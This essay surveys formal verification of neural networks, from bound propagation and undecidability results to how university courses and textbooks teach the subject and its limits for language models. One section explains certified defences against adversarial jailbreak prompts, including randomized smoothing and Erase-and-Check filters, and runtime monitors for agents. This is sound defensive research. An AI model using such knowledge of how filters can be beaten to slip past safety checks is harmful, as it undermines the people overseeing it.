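Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the difference between a network's numbers and what they represent. To reduce the gap, Casadio and colleagues generate variants of a sentence by changing characters, words or the whole sentence, and enclose the variants' vectors in a box. They then rotate the box to fit the vectors more closely. If the vectors lie along a diagonal, an upright box around them is mostly empty, while a rotated one can be very thin.

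These boxes were easier to verify than the balls and contained more unseen sentences of the right kind. Both their size and their shape contributed to the improvement. Training the classifier against attacks within such boxes helped further, and worked better than training on ordinary attacks or adding more examples. The proofs, some produced with Marabou, start from the sentence vector, so they cover the classifier but not the network that produces the vector.

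### Which transformers verifiers have handled

Verifiers that support attention have so far been applied mostly to small classifiers. In 2022, Liao and colleagues knew of only two earlier lines of such work, one by Shi and colleagues, and both verified classifiers of sentiment in short texts. Those verifiers compute a lower bound on the difference between the correct label's score and the next highest, which proves robustness if it is positive.

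Liao and colleagues instead used exact constraints to search for the smallest change that alters the label. *Vertex-Softmax* notes that their exact result applies to networks with sparsemax, a substitute for softmax that is piecewise linear, like a ReLU. A solver can encode sparsemax exactly, though the products in the attention scores still require quadratic constraints. The result therefore does not transfer to the softmax attention that language models use.

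Wei and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes, each with self-attention, to recognise MNIST digits, and tested them with l-infinity changes. They also verified a text classifier trained on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. On both tasks, their bounds certified more inputs than the existing linear bounds. Each network returns one label, so these experiments did not involve generated text.

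The work published in 2026 still does not extend to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention mechanisms through up to four layers of a synthetic transformer. Its case study on pruning, which removes parts of a network, uses a model with two heads and 1,218 parameters. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool for recurrent, graph, video and other networks, but its list of supported layers and activation functions includes neither attention nor softmax.

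DeepSeek reports that its language model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 550 million times as many as the pruning model. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition, an image classifier, had only 138 million. Language models are also deeper than the verified transformers, and they generate text.

### What no algorithm can decide

Some obstacles would remain even with faster computers and tighter bounds. Bollig studies recurrent networks that read a string of letters and return a score, using ReLUs for the internal state and a sigmoid for the score. He proves that no algorithm can always determine whether such a network gives at least one string a score of ½ or more.

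The proof begins with Post's correspondence problem. Two tables translate each letter into a string of zeros and ones, and the problem is to decide whether some word has the same translation in both. For example, if the first table translates a as 1 and b as 11, and the second translates a as 11 and b as 1, then "ab" becomes 111 in both. The problem is known to be undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case of it.

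Bollig stores each translation in a single number p, which starts at 0. For every new digit u, the rule is:

```
p → (p + u) / 2
```

The string 110 gives 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.375. In his puzzle, every letter's translation starts with 1, so different translations give different numbers. If the two tables give p1 and p2, the quantity s = (p1 + 1 − p2)/2 equals ½ exactly when the translations match.

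Bollig replaces the condition s = ½ with s·(1 − s) ≥ ¼, which is equivalent because s·(1 − s) reaches its maximum of ¼ only at s = ½. A probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between states with fixed probabilities, can compute these quantities. Bollig constructs a recurrent network that simulates the automaton and shifts the threshold to ½. An algorithm that could answer his question for every network would therefore solve Post's problem.

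The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and strings of any length. Each new digit makes p longer, but a 32-bit floating-point number holds only 24 significant binary digits. A network on a real computer has finitely many internal states, so an algorithm could in principle examine them all, but a network that stores 100 such numbers could have about 10^963 states. In one of Bollig's exercises, students show that the question becomes decidable if a step function with outputs 0 and 1 replaces the ReLU, which also leaves finitely many states. Limiting the length of the strings also makes the question decidable, because the recurrent network can then be unrolled into an ordinary one.

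Bollig does not prove a matching theorem for transformers, but he notes that the general architecture is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer program can. He therefore calls finding restricted architectures for which interesting properties are decidable a crucial area for future research. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) state that verifying transformers is undecidable, and that transformers become Turing-complete when they can write down intermediate steps, as many language models do before answering.

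These results concern idealised transformers whose text can grow without limit, and the proof that Bollig cites also allows unlimited precision. A deployed model reads a limited number of tokens, so checking every input would in principle settle any checkable property. This is impossible in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens give about 10^4,699 full-length inputs. The immediate obstacles to verifying deployed models are loose bounds and the number of cases.

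### Specifying a harmless or true answer

Even a perfect verifier could not prove that an answer is harmless or true without a mathematical definition of "harmless" or "true", and these are as hard to define as what counts as a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi makes the same point about translating English into Hindi. Bollig leaves open what a useful specification for transformers could be.

Casadio and colleagues mention a user who asks whether it is safe to take certain painkillers with a glass of wine. The right answer depends on the drug, the dose and the person. A formal postcondition would have to accept every sufficiently careful answer, however it is worded, and reject every dangerous one. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, and details about a poison may be useful to a pharmacist but dangerous to give to someone else.

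A specification for a language model could forbid a list of words. A computer can check this exactly, but dangerous instructions may contain none of the listed words, while a sensible warning may contain several. The specification could instead require that a second network classify every answer as acceptable. This postcondition is precise, but a proof would show only that the second network accepts the answers, and its classifications can be wrong. Checking whether an answer is true also requires a reference. A program can compare a stated population figure with a database, but no database covers everything people ask about.

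Some requirements for language models are precise. For example, an answer may have to be valid JSON, a common data format, or a software agent may have to ask for confirmation before deleting a file. For a classifier inside the system, such as the one that recognises questions about the chatbot's identity, a verifier can at least prove that the label stays the same across a region of inputs.

### Guarantees that work at full size

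For large language models, researchers therefore prove weaker or different claims. *Vertex-Softmax* reviews these approaches and notes that they certify wrappers (programs around the model), distributions of prompts, tests or recorded behaviour, rather than the worst case of the transformer's own computation. The table below lists the main kinds of guarantee, with proofs about small models for comparison:

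| Method | What it guarantees | Main condition | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound over prompts | A limit on the average failure rate | New prompts resemble the sample, and the failures are judged correctly | Companies and regulators deciding on a release |
| Smoothing or filtering of prompts | A filter's decision survives a few changed tokens | The attacker stays within the limit | Operators who expect attacks |
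| Bound on output probabilities | A limit on the chance of a forbidden answer to one prompt | A precise test for forbidden answers | Developers concerned about rare failures |
| Runtime monitor | The system blocks actions that break a stated rule | The monitor sees every relevant action | Operators of software agents |
| Proof guided by internal mechanisms | A small network behaves as described on a whole set of inputs | The network is small enough | Researchers testing an explanation |

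### Statistical bounds over prompts

A tester can bound the average failure rate by drawing prompts at random from a stated distribution and judging the answers. If 1,000 answers contain no failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Each day, a service that receives a million similar prompts could still produce up to about 3,000 failures.

Conformal methods use a related argument about ranks. Suppose each of 99 past answers has an error score, and a new prompt comes from the same distribution. The chance that the new answer scores higher than all 99 is at most 1%, so its score will be no higher than the highest past score with a probability of at least 99%. This argument requires no knowledge of the network. Tumlin and colleagues use conformal inference in *NNV3* for networks too large for exact methods, and the computing time depends only on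 how long the network takes to run.

A guarantee about the average failure rate over prompts suits ordinary use better than attacks. An attacker chooses prompts that are rare in the sample, so even a very low average doesn't rule out a prompt that always causes a failure. The average may also hide a high failure rate for a small group of users, for example those who write in a less common language. Collections of difficult prompts, such as PromptBench and SafetyBench, can reveal these failures, but passing them proves nothing about other prompts.

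### Smoothing and filtering prompts

Randomized smoothing can protect a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, so one version hides random tokens instead. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the filter sees many copies of it, each showing only ten randomly chosen tokens. If an attacker replaces two tokens, the probability that a copy shows neither of them is:

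```
(90/100) · (89/99) = 0.81
```

The attack can therefore change the probability of any label by at most 0.19. If the filter labels 95% of all possible copies as harmful, it still labels at least 76% as harmful after the attack, so "harmful" wins the vote. If the attack replaces five tokens, at least 53% are still labeled harmful, but replacing six could change the result. As with images, the operator has to estimate the 95% from a sample. The harder problem is that ten tokens out of 100 may be too few to show what a prompt asks for.

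Erase-and-Check, a method by Kumar and colleagues, protects a harmful-prompt filter without a vote. If an attacker may append up to 20 tokens to a harmful prompt, Erase-and-Check runs the filter on the prompt as received, then again after erasing the last token, the last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original harmful prompt, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original. However, a harmless prompt also has 21 chances to trigger the filter by mistake. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions grows quickly. A 100-token prompt that may include up to two inserted tokens has 5,051 versions to check.

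Both methods guarantee only the filter's decision, and the filter may still misjudge the original prompt. Neither method directly certifies a free-form answer, because good answers to the same prompt rarely have identical wording, which leaves no label to vote on.

### Output probabilities and runtime monitors

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can calculate the exact probability of an answer by multiplying its tokens' probabilities. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01. If a search finds acceptable answers whose probabilities add up to 0.97, we know without random sampling that the chance of an unacceptable answer to that prompt is at most 0.03.

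The search works only for short answers. Even if the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, the most likely 100-token answer has a probability of only about 0.00003. Sampling works for longer answers, but rare answers require many samples. To show with 95% confidence that a forbidden answer has a probability below one in a million, a tester needs about three million samples in which it never appears. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) belongs to the work on probabilistic rather than worst-case guarantees.

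Runtime monitors such as AgentSpec, RvLLM and ProbGuard check a system while it runs. The operator writes a rule, such as requiring confirmation before any file is deleted, and the monitor enforces it, so no one has to predict everything the model might do. This suits agents whose actions a program can inspect. It is less useful for conversation, where the harm may lie in the meaning of a sentence.

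### Proofs guided by internal mechanisms

Researchers can still prove worst-case claims about small transformers, and knowing how the network works helps. One of Bollig's exercises is to construct an attention head that returns the largest number in a sequence. In the solution, every query is 1, and each token's key and value are both the token's number, so the largest number gets the highest score. Bollig uses hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score. With ordinary softmax, the head returns about 6.79 for the sequence 3, 7, 4, because the smaller numbers also get some weight.

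Someone who understands this mechanism can bound the error without examining cases. If the largest of n numbers exceeds all the others by at least g, the others together receive a weight of at most:

```
(n − 1) · e^(−g)
```

With three numbers and a gap of 3, this is about 0.1. The bound holds for every such sequence, whereas a general verifier might have to split the inputs into many boxes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions an earlier proof that used hand-written invariants of this kind for a small transformer that returns the largest of K numbers.

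That work tries to certify the mechanisms with a more general method. Interpretability researchers often describe what an attention head does on one input, and the certificate shows whether the description holds for nearby inputs. The method uses constrained polynomial zonotopes (CPZs), which can keep products of generators instead of replacing them with linear bounds. For example, if x = ε1, then x·x = ε1², whose range is exactly [0, 1]. The paper does not cover replacing one token with another, and it leaves open whether the method's advantage in the tiny pruning model carries over to real attention heads.

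*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a more theoretical approach that uses correspondences between kinds of transformer and well-understood machines to predict what an architecture can and cannot do. Jiang and colleagues verify programs in C-RASP, a small language that captures much of what transformers can learn. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced by counting the opening and closing ones read so far. It rejects the string if the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones or if the totals differ at the end.

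Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and use an existing model checker to prove, for example, that two programs accept the same strings of any length. Learning and checking a program took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. The general problem is undecidable even for C-RASP, so the checker can't settle every case. Each proof also covers only the C-RASP program, which the method learns from examples rather than from a transformer's weights, so a transformer trained on the same examples may behave differently.

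## How the texts present the limits of scale

Students who learn verification from a textbook read little about its distance from language models. Albarghouthi gives scalability one paragraph, in the last chapter of his book. He writes that the newest networks have billions of parameters and keep growing, that constraint solving is already "not very scalable", and that abstraction tends to lose precision as the number of operations rises. Two chapters earlier he is more cheerful, and reports that abstraction has worked on "relatively large" networks. The other authors are about as brief:

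| Text | Year | Statement about size |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2020 preprint | Many of the algorithms can verify networks as large as the aircraft networks, which have 300 hidden neurons |
| Albarghouthi | 2021 | Abstraction has worked on up to a million neurons and more than thirty layers; new networks have billions of parameters |
| Singh and colleagues | 2025 | Abstract domains can scale to millions of neurons, or more than 100 layers |
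| Bollig | 2026 | Scalability is essential, since networks can have millions of parameters |
| *A Guide to Neural Network Verification* | undated | "Scalability challenges" appear in the last of four phases, under advanced topics |

The tutorials mostly discuss the speed of one method, as Tsao does for mixed-integer programming and Isac for Marabou.

### Neurons, parameters and easy properties

Albarghouthi's million counts neurons and the billions count parameters, so the two figures don't show that verification was short by a factor of a thousand in 2021. The ratio of parameters to neurons varies from network to network. In a fully connected network, every neuron has a separate weight for each value in the layer before. The largest MNIST classifier that Liu and colleagues tested has 1,536 hidden neurons and about 532,000 parameters. (One list in their preprint gives its layers 25 neurons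 each instead of 256.) A convolutional network reuses its weights across the image. A 3-by-3 filter has ten parameters, including its constant, and if it produces one value for each pixel of a 224-by-224 image, it accounts for 50,176 neurons. One of the two papers behind Albarghouthi's million is about convolutional networks, so the parameter count may be much lower than a reader would guess.

Singh and colleagues refer to networks with millions of neurons "or" more than 100 layers, so a single network need not have both. The number of layers also does not show what the layers compute, which matters because attention is much harder to bound than a ReLU.

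Neither unit measures how hard the proof was. Albarghouthi is careful to add that nearly all the work so far concerns small changes to images, and that nobody knows whether verification will work for rotated images, a changed background in a video call, or malware detection. Without that qualification, "a million neurons" would sound like a general result about networks of that size.

The texts also differ in what they call "realistic". Liu and colleagues use the word for the aircraft networks, while Singh and colleagues use it for networks with millions of neurons. Both uses are defensible, because a small controller can be a real product, but students who read only one of the texts will get very different ideas of what verifiers can do, depending on which one they read.

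### Timings from code written for teaching

Among these texts, only the one by Liu and colleagues shows methods running out of time. They tested the robustness of three MNIST classifiers, using 25 images and two perturbation sizes for each, and allowed 2,500 seconds for each of the 150 resulting problems. Their implementations of Reluplex, Planet and ReluVal finished none of them. They also measured the share of true properties that each algorithm recognised. Algorithms with a high share took several orders of magnitude longer than those with a low share, though the relationship was unclear among the weaker algorithms.

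This limit may come partly from the implementation, since Liu and colleagues warn that they preferred readable code to fast code. Their Reluplex, for instance, splits a neuron as soon as its rule is broken, whereas the original first tries to repair the values without splitting. They conclude that complete algorithms suit smaller networks "at least at this point and this implementation".

The aircraft experiment could mislead students, who could cite this one benchmark to show that verification is hopelessly slow, instantaneous or unreliable, depending on the method. Liu and colleagues fixed three of the network's five inputs to make the property faster to verify, so a proof covers only a small part of the original problem. Even then, three methods based on exact encodings or exact sets ran for 24 hours without an answer, and Reluplex took about 49 minutes. ConvDual, an incomplete method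 based on duality, proved the property in less than a millisecond. MaxSens, another incomplete method, wrongly reported a violation.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of bounds is more informative because it isolates one cause. For an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons each, they let every pixel change by 0.004, about one step of brightness, and compared each method's intervals with the exact ranges. Interval arithmetic took 97 microseconds, zonotopes took 8.7 milliseconds, and a method that solves linear programs took 30 seconds. Among these three, slower methods gave tighter bounds. Most methods' bounds became looser with depth, which supports Albarghouthi's remark about precision. The trend was less clear for zonotopes and linear programs, and Liu and colleagues say that two networks are too few to settle it.

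### Which limits faster hardware could ease

The texts give several reasons for the limits of scale but rarely distinguish them. The distinction matters to a student deciding whether to wait for better machines.

| Reason | Who gives it | What faster hardware would change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases in the worst case | All four groups of authors | Very little |
| Loss of precision | Albarghouthi, Liu and colleagues, Singh and colleagues | Nothing for a given method, but a more precise method becomes affordable |
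| Time and memory | Albarghouthi, Liu and colleagues, Singh and colleagues | A great deal |
| Missing specifications | Albarghouthi, Bollig, Singh and colleagues | Nothing |
| No access to the weights | Singh and colleagues | Nothing |

If each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more unstable neurons in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024. Better algorithms have helped far more, because they close most branches early. But in the worst case, the number of cases still doubles with each unstable neuron for all of these algorithms.

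Faster hardware does not make a given method more precise. For the small network with two ReLUs, interval arithmetic returns an upper bound of 4 on any computer. A faster computer can, however, run a method that needs more computation, such as branch and bound, in the time that interval arithmetic used to take. Albarghouthi mentions a version of the polyhedron domain for graphics processors as an example of what large networks require.

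The texts mention only in passing that saving memory can reduce precision. For a layer of 10,000 neurons after a million unstable neurons, a zonotope needs 10 billion coefficients, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. If the verifier drops generators to save memory, the proof may fail, and a student may blame the abstract domain instead of the dropped generators.

Better hardware cannot make up for a missing specification. Singh and colleagues explain that "global" properties, which cover inputs far from any known example, are hard to state for images and text because a single pixel or word coordinate has no clear meaning. Researchers use local properties instead, which Singh and colleagues call "not ideal" but better than testing, since each one covers infinitely many unseen inputs.

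The texts also point out that their verifiers need the network's parameters. An outsider therefore can't apply these methods to a closed model, whatever its size, though its developer can.

Albarghouthi also notes that a self-driving car contains cameras, video encoding and control software as well as a neural network, and that a serious claim about the car has to cover all of them. The whole system is larger than the network, and its parts may need different proof techniques. A proof that the car stays on the road must also hold for any number of time steps, which requires an inductive argument as well as more computation.

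### An argument that confuses two limits

Singh and colleagues begin their account of verification with undecidability, and their reasoning could confuse a beginner. They argue that network verification is undecidable in general because a network can be written as a program and program verification is undecidable. This doesn't follow, since a special case of an undecidable problem may be decidable. Their next sentence gives such a case, the robustness of feed-forward ReLU networks. Proving undecidability requires the reverse, encoding an undecidable problem as a question about networks, as Bollig does for recurrent ones.

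They then write that the best verifiers are "therefore" incomplete in general. But complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks, and Reluplex is one. It fails on large networks because it takes too long to run. A student should keep these two limits separate, because a faster verifier may overcome the time limit but cannot overcome undecidability.

### The ETH Zurich schedules

University courses can react to new models faster than books can. In the overview that ETH Zurich (2022) published for its course, the list of topics ended with fairness. A year later ETH Zurich added a fourth part on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, though the schedule gave it only the last session before Christmas. The weekly sessions since then divide as follows:

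| Autumn | Sessions | Certification | Language models | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2025 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Certification kept its four weeks, while language models went from one week to four. The course dropped its two fairness sessions and a session on regulation and synthetic data. But certification did lose some time within its four weeks. In 2024, ETH Zurich taught certified training in a separate session and covered the combination of logic and deep learning in another in November. In 2025, certified training, branch and bound, and logic shared one session, and the introduction to the course project took up part of the session on randomized smoothing.

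ETH Zurich held a single session on language models in 2024, which covered current research and had no exercises. In 2025 it held four, all with exercises.

Certification appears in none of the four titles, nor in the course overview's entries on language models. It could still come up, for example if a lecturer discusses a certified prompt filter in the session on attacks and defences. But the order of the sessions suggests that students learn to certify one kind of network and attack another, since they finish certification on 22 October and start on attacks against language models a week later.

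The tentative schedule for the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026) has the same sequence in a shorter form. It lists a single lecture on formal methods for robustness, on 2 February, and one two days later on jailbreaking language models, which means getting them to ignore their safety training. A lecture on conformal prediction, which can be used with language models, comes two weeks after that, but students would have to make the connection across several unrelated lectures.

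### What a reader of one text would conclude

Students have to infer from these statements about scale that current methods do not verify deployed language models, and some texts make this much easier than others.

Albarghouthi gives readers the best chance of recognizing the limits of scale. He contrasts networks that have billions of parameters with verification methods that have reached a million neurons, and calls the challenge "incredible". He also mentions early evidence that the ideas apply to natural language, but does not say how small the models were. The survey by Liu and colleagues shows that complete methods can fail on small image classifiers, and readers could extrapolate to larger networks. But the survey defines verification for feed-forward networks, and its introduction mentions language processing as an application of neural networks, so nothing prompts readers to ask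 about transformers.

Bollig explains why some questions about idealised networks cannot be answered by any algorithm. Readers may overestimate how much this explains about deployed models, whose inputs are limited in length. His remark that networks can have "millions" of parameters is also odd for notes released in 2026 with a chapter on transformers.

The monograph by Singh and colleagues is the most likely to mislead readers about scale. Its introduction lists "the set of tokens generated by a language model" among the possible outputs of a network to verify, and three pages later says that abstract domains scale to realistic networks. Each statement is fair by itself, since the definition of a specification covers generated text, but together they suggest that someone has verified a language model of realistic size.

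One sentence with a dated comparison would prevent most of these misunderstandings. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 5,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. This comparison is crude, because parameter counts poorly predict how hard a network is to verify, but it gives a newcomer the right order of magnitude.

### The case for teaching foundations

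Bollig and Albarghouthi have reasons for focusing on topics other than scale. Bollig puts theory before optimal algorithms because he wants to convey what it means to verify a network. Albarghouthi also aims to teach foundational ideas. He observes that proofs about programs still follow the pattern of Turing's 1949 proof, which established a fact about each instruction and then combined them, as do proofs about networks. In a footnote, he asks "readers from the future" whether quantum or DNA computers have replaced the graphics cards of 2021.

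The field's recent history supports the texts' choice to give current limits little space. If Albarghouthi had built his book around the limits of 2021, much of it would be wrong by now. Verifiers now take minutes on aircraft queries that used to take hours, while the soundness of the interval rule and the NP-completeness proof have not changed. Liu and colleagues also limited the material that would date quickly. The published edition of their survey has a section of about two pages on computational efficiency and whole chapters on algorithms.

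This is a good argument against a long chapter on current limits, but a weaker one against a short, dated statement, which an author can revise without changing the rest of the book. An engineer also cannot tell from the foundations whether to try a verifier on a particular model. An engineer who knows only that the problem is NP-complete might give up on a network that α,β-CROWN could verify in seconds, and one who knows only that abstract interpretation is sound might spend months trying to apply it to a chatbot.

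## What students practise and what they gain

Students learn more about a verifier's limits by building a small one and running it on several networks than by reading a paragraph in a textbook. Most of the courses therefore include programming, research reading or both.

### Exercises, projects and seminars

At ETH Zurich, the teachers strongly recommend trying the weekly exercises before looking at the solutions, because the exam has a similar style. According to the instructions in a student's repository, *ReliableAI 2022 Course Project* (fiskrt, 2022), students had to program a verifier for the 2022 group project. The teachers supplied ten image classifiers, two practice cases for each, and a template with one function to complete using DeepPoly. They kept separate test cases for the final evaluation. The template always answers "not verified", which is never unsound but scores 0 points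 under the instructions, so students have to earn their points through precision.

Students in Northeastern's *Verifiable Machine Learning* course do their coding assignments in notebooks that can run in a web browser, according to the syllabus (Everett, 2025). In the paper sessions, each student presents a recent paper for three to five minutes, and the class then discusses one paper that everyone has read, such as the one on β-CROWN. For the final project, students apply ideas from the course to their own research or re-implement a paper from scratch.

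The Technical University of Munich has a seminar and a practical course. In the seminar, *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, each student studies one research paper and reviews the work of two classmates. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Koller and Ladner (2024) offer three topics for the practical course: designing networks that are easier to verify, programming attacks, and robust reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They introduce the subject by plotting a digit classifier's output for one sample, then for many samples, then for the whole set that a verifier computes.

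Vanderbilt University's *Machine Learning Verification* (2020) was a reading course. Students read the Reluplex and Marabou papers in the third week and papers on abstract interpretation and symbolic intervals in the fourth. They then spent two weeks on the survey by Liu and colleagues and discussed their projects in the eighth week. For *Neural Networks in Formal Verification* (2024), Beckert, Kirsten and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology assign papers and expect each student to find one or two more.

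The three courses that publish a breakdown of the grade reward different work:

| Course | Work and share of the grade |
|---|---|
| Northeastern | Final project 50%, coding assignments 25%, participation 25% |
| Munich seminar | Paper of about ten pages 40%, talk of 30–40 minutes 40%, reviews 20% |
| Karlsruhe seminar | Talk 60%, report of seven to eight pages 30%, bonus points for discussion and new ideas 10% |

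A student can do well in either seminar without writing any code.

### Building a verifier step by step

University of Luxembourg's *Project 2* (2025) is an assignment for one to three students. They receive code that reads the two standard input files, an ONNX file containing the network and a VNN-LIB file containing the property. They also get a settings file for α,β-CROWN. The work has seven parts:

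1. Install α,β-CROWN and run its examples.
2. Program bound propagation in C++ with intervals, symbolic intervals and DeepPoly, and compare the results with α,β-CROWN's.
3. Determine whether DeepPoly always gives the best bounds, and find an example if it doesn't.
4. Make the domains more precise and demonstrate the improvement.
5. Write a version of all three algorithms for graphics processors.
6. Explain how to make a network more robust.
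7. As an optional extra, define a new abstract domain and prove its rules sound.

Students submit their code, a written soundness proof for the three domains and speed measurements for the graphics processor. They also present the project in class or record a video of up to ten minutes. The assignment does not list the points for each part.

Symbolic intervals store a neuron's bounds as formulas in the inputs. In their basic form, they replace the formulas with plain numbers at an unstable ReLU. The small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) shows what students should find when they compare the domains:

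| Case | True range of y | Intervals | Symbolic intervals | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 from −1 to 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | [0, 3] |
| x1 from 0.5 to 1, x2 from −0.5 to 0.5 | [1, 2] | [0, 3] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| x1 and x2 from −1 to 1, with 0.1 added inside both ReLUs | [0, 2.2] | [0, 4.2] | [0, 4.2] | [−1.8, 3.15] |

In the first case, the table uses DeepPoly's flat lower line. Symbolic intervals help in the second case because both ReLUs are stable, so the formulas for r1 and r2 add up to exactly 2·x1. The third case is an answer to part 3, because DeepPoly's lower bound is worse than the one from plain intervals. For part 4, a student could keep the tightest bound that any domain gives or split the input box.

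### Telling "not proved" from "false"

One instruction in the Luxembourg assignment blurs this distinction. If all the lower bounds are above zero, the program should return UNSAT, meaning no counterexample exists. Otherwise it should return SAT and an adversarial example.

Suppose the claim is that y stays below 2.5 on the original square. The program checks whether 2.5 − y is always positive. DeepPoly's lower bound for this expression is −0.5, so the program has to return SAT. But the claim is true, so no adversarial example exists. A careful student would have the program return SAT only after running the network on an input and confirming that the output violates the claim, and would add a third answer for the remaining cases.

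α,β-CROWN has this third answer. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, a query returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". One example also sets a time limit of 30 seconds. *Verification Taxonomy*, a chapter of the online guide, describes complete methods as never returning "unknown", but students who run one with a time limit will soon see otherwise.

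Students can easily misread the terms SAT and UNSAT. In his Marabou tutorial, Isac defines SAT as the existence of an input that breaks the property, so a developer usually hopes for UNSAT. Students can load a network from a file or build a query in Python by entering each variable's bounds, each equation and each ReLU. Building the query takes longer, but it lets students see that they are describing a counterexample, not the property they want. The tutorial ends with a repository of exercises.

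### Writing a property that a computer can check

The tutorial for the specification language Vehicle trains this skill most directly. Students start with the aircraft property that forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and they have to express both conditions in numbers. "Straight ahead" becomes a distance from 1,500 to 1,800 and an angle within 0.06 radians of zero, while "approaching" becomes a minimum heading and two minimum speeds.

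The harder exercises leave more decisions to the student. In the easiest, students run the finished example. In a moderate one, they write another aircraft property, which requires converting the network's outputs as well as its inputs. In the hardest, they receive a classifier for iris flowers and its dataset, and have to invent "obvious properties" themselves. For example, a student might require the network to classify any flower with very small petals as *Iris setosa*, and would have to decide how small the petals must be and what range to allow for the other measurements.

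The Luxembourg assignment shows how easily a specification can be meaningless. Its sample VNN-LIB file contains the condition that output Y0 is at most output Y1 or the reverse, which is true of any two numbers. VNN-LIB files describe counterexamples, so every permitted input counts as one, whatever the network does. The sample is there to show the syntax, but a verifier would accept it without reporting an error.

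### Reading what a certificate covers

A correct proof can still be easy to misread. Komendantskaya (2019) gives an example, perhaps unintentionally, in *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses*. Her perceptron, a network with a single neuron, should compute "and", returning 1 only if both inputs are 1. She uses F*, a programming language connected to a solver, to prove that it returns 1 whenever both inputs are at least 0.5.

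The neuron multiplies its inputs by 0.194 and 0.195 and compares the sum with a threshold of 0.184. The sum is 0.1945 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.195 for (0, 1). Both are above the threshold, so the neuron returns 1 in both cases. The network therefore does not compute "and", which should return 0 for (0, 1). The proof is still correct, because it covers only inputs of at least 0.5 and this error occurs outside that region.

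The aircraft example in the Vehicle tutorial has a similar lesson about counterexamples. Marabou finds one for the chosen network, and Vehicle prints its five input values. The intruder's heading is printed as 3.09999732, but the property applies only from 3.10 upwards, so the printed input is not strictly a counterexample. Rounding is the likely cause, and a student can discover the problem only by checking the precondition as well as running the network.

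The counterexample is also little evidence about the safety of the aircraft system. When Katz and colleagues tested this property in 2017, they excluded three of the 45 networks, including the one in the tutorial. Those three handle situations in which the aircraft will not reach similar altitudes for a minute or more, so "clear of conflict" can be reasonable advice. The comments in the tutorial's code give distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, but the original numbers are in feet. A speed of 980 metres per second would be almost three times the speed of sound. Vehicle checks that the input has five entries, but it cannot check their units.

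Li and colleagues have an exercise in which the scope depends on a small tolerance. To prove that a controller brings a machine to rest, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function V, a quantity that is zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere, and lower after every time step. The example asks α,β-CROWN to prove, for every state in a square:

```
V(next state) − V(state) + 0.1·V(state) < 0.000001
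```

This guarantees that V falls whenever it is at least 0.00001. Below that value, V may rise slightly, so the proof does not guarantee that the machine settles exactly at the resting state. The proof also doesn't show that the next state is still inside the square. Li and colleagues say they have simplified the condition, and they treat the full problem later in the tutorial.

A certificate also applies to the particular file that the verifier analysed. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse an ONNX translation of the trained network, and that ONNX has no formally defined meaning. The format's documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. Students could practise checking the translation by comparing its outputs with those of the original network, but none of the courses here lists such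 an exercise.

### Trading precision for time

Everett lists five learning outcomes: understanding the practical trade-offs between relaxations, attacking models, quantifying uncertainty, implementing verification, and applying these techniques to safety-critical problems.

An earlier ETH Zurich project allowed seven minutes for each verification task, so students had to trade precision against running time. Ho and Hsu, in *Reliable and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Project*, first used a linear-programming solver for every layer. On their test image, this was fast enough for all the networks except one with layers of 1,024 neurons. They then replaced the solver with interval analysis one layer at a time and recorded how the running time and output bounds changed. They write that they want to verify robustness "as sound as possible", but both methods are sound, and they are giving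 up precision. This is only one team's wording, but it shows that students can handle the trade-off well in code and still confuse two of the subject's basic terms.

A shorter exercise comes with auto_LiRPA, the library for computing bounds. Its beginner script computes bounds for the same image classifier with intervals, CROWN-IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN. Students can add a timer to see how much longer the tighter bounds take to compute.

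The *Conference Tutorials* for NNV, the tool that Tumlin and colleagues describe, also cover when to use a statistical method, conformal prediction, in a tutorial on medical images. Other exercises give students starter code for the aircraft networks, traffic signs and cruise control. In March 2026, NNV's developers also helped run a half-day lab on the verification competition at AAAI, a large AI conference, with demonstrations that run in a browser.

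### Knowing both logic and machine learning

The best-documented difficulty is that students need two kinds of preparation. The Munich seminar requires good knowledge of both logic and machine learning, which students can show by having passed a course in each. ETH Zurich assumes a background in mathematics and machine learning but does not formally require it. It reviews prerequisites in the first exercise session and expects students to learn PyTorch, a library for building networks, before the course. Everett has no prerequisites.

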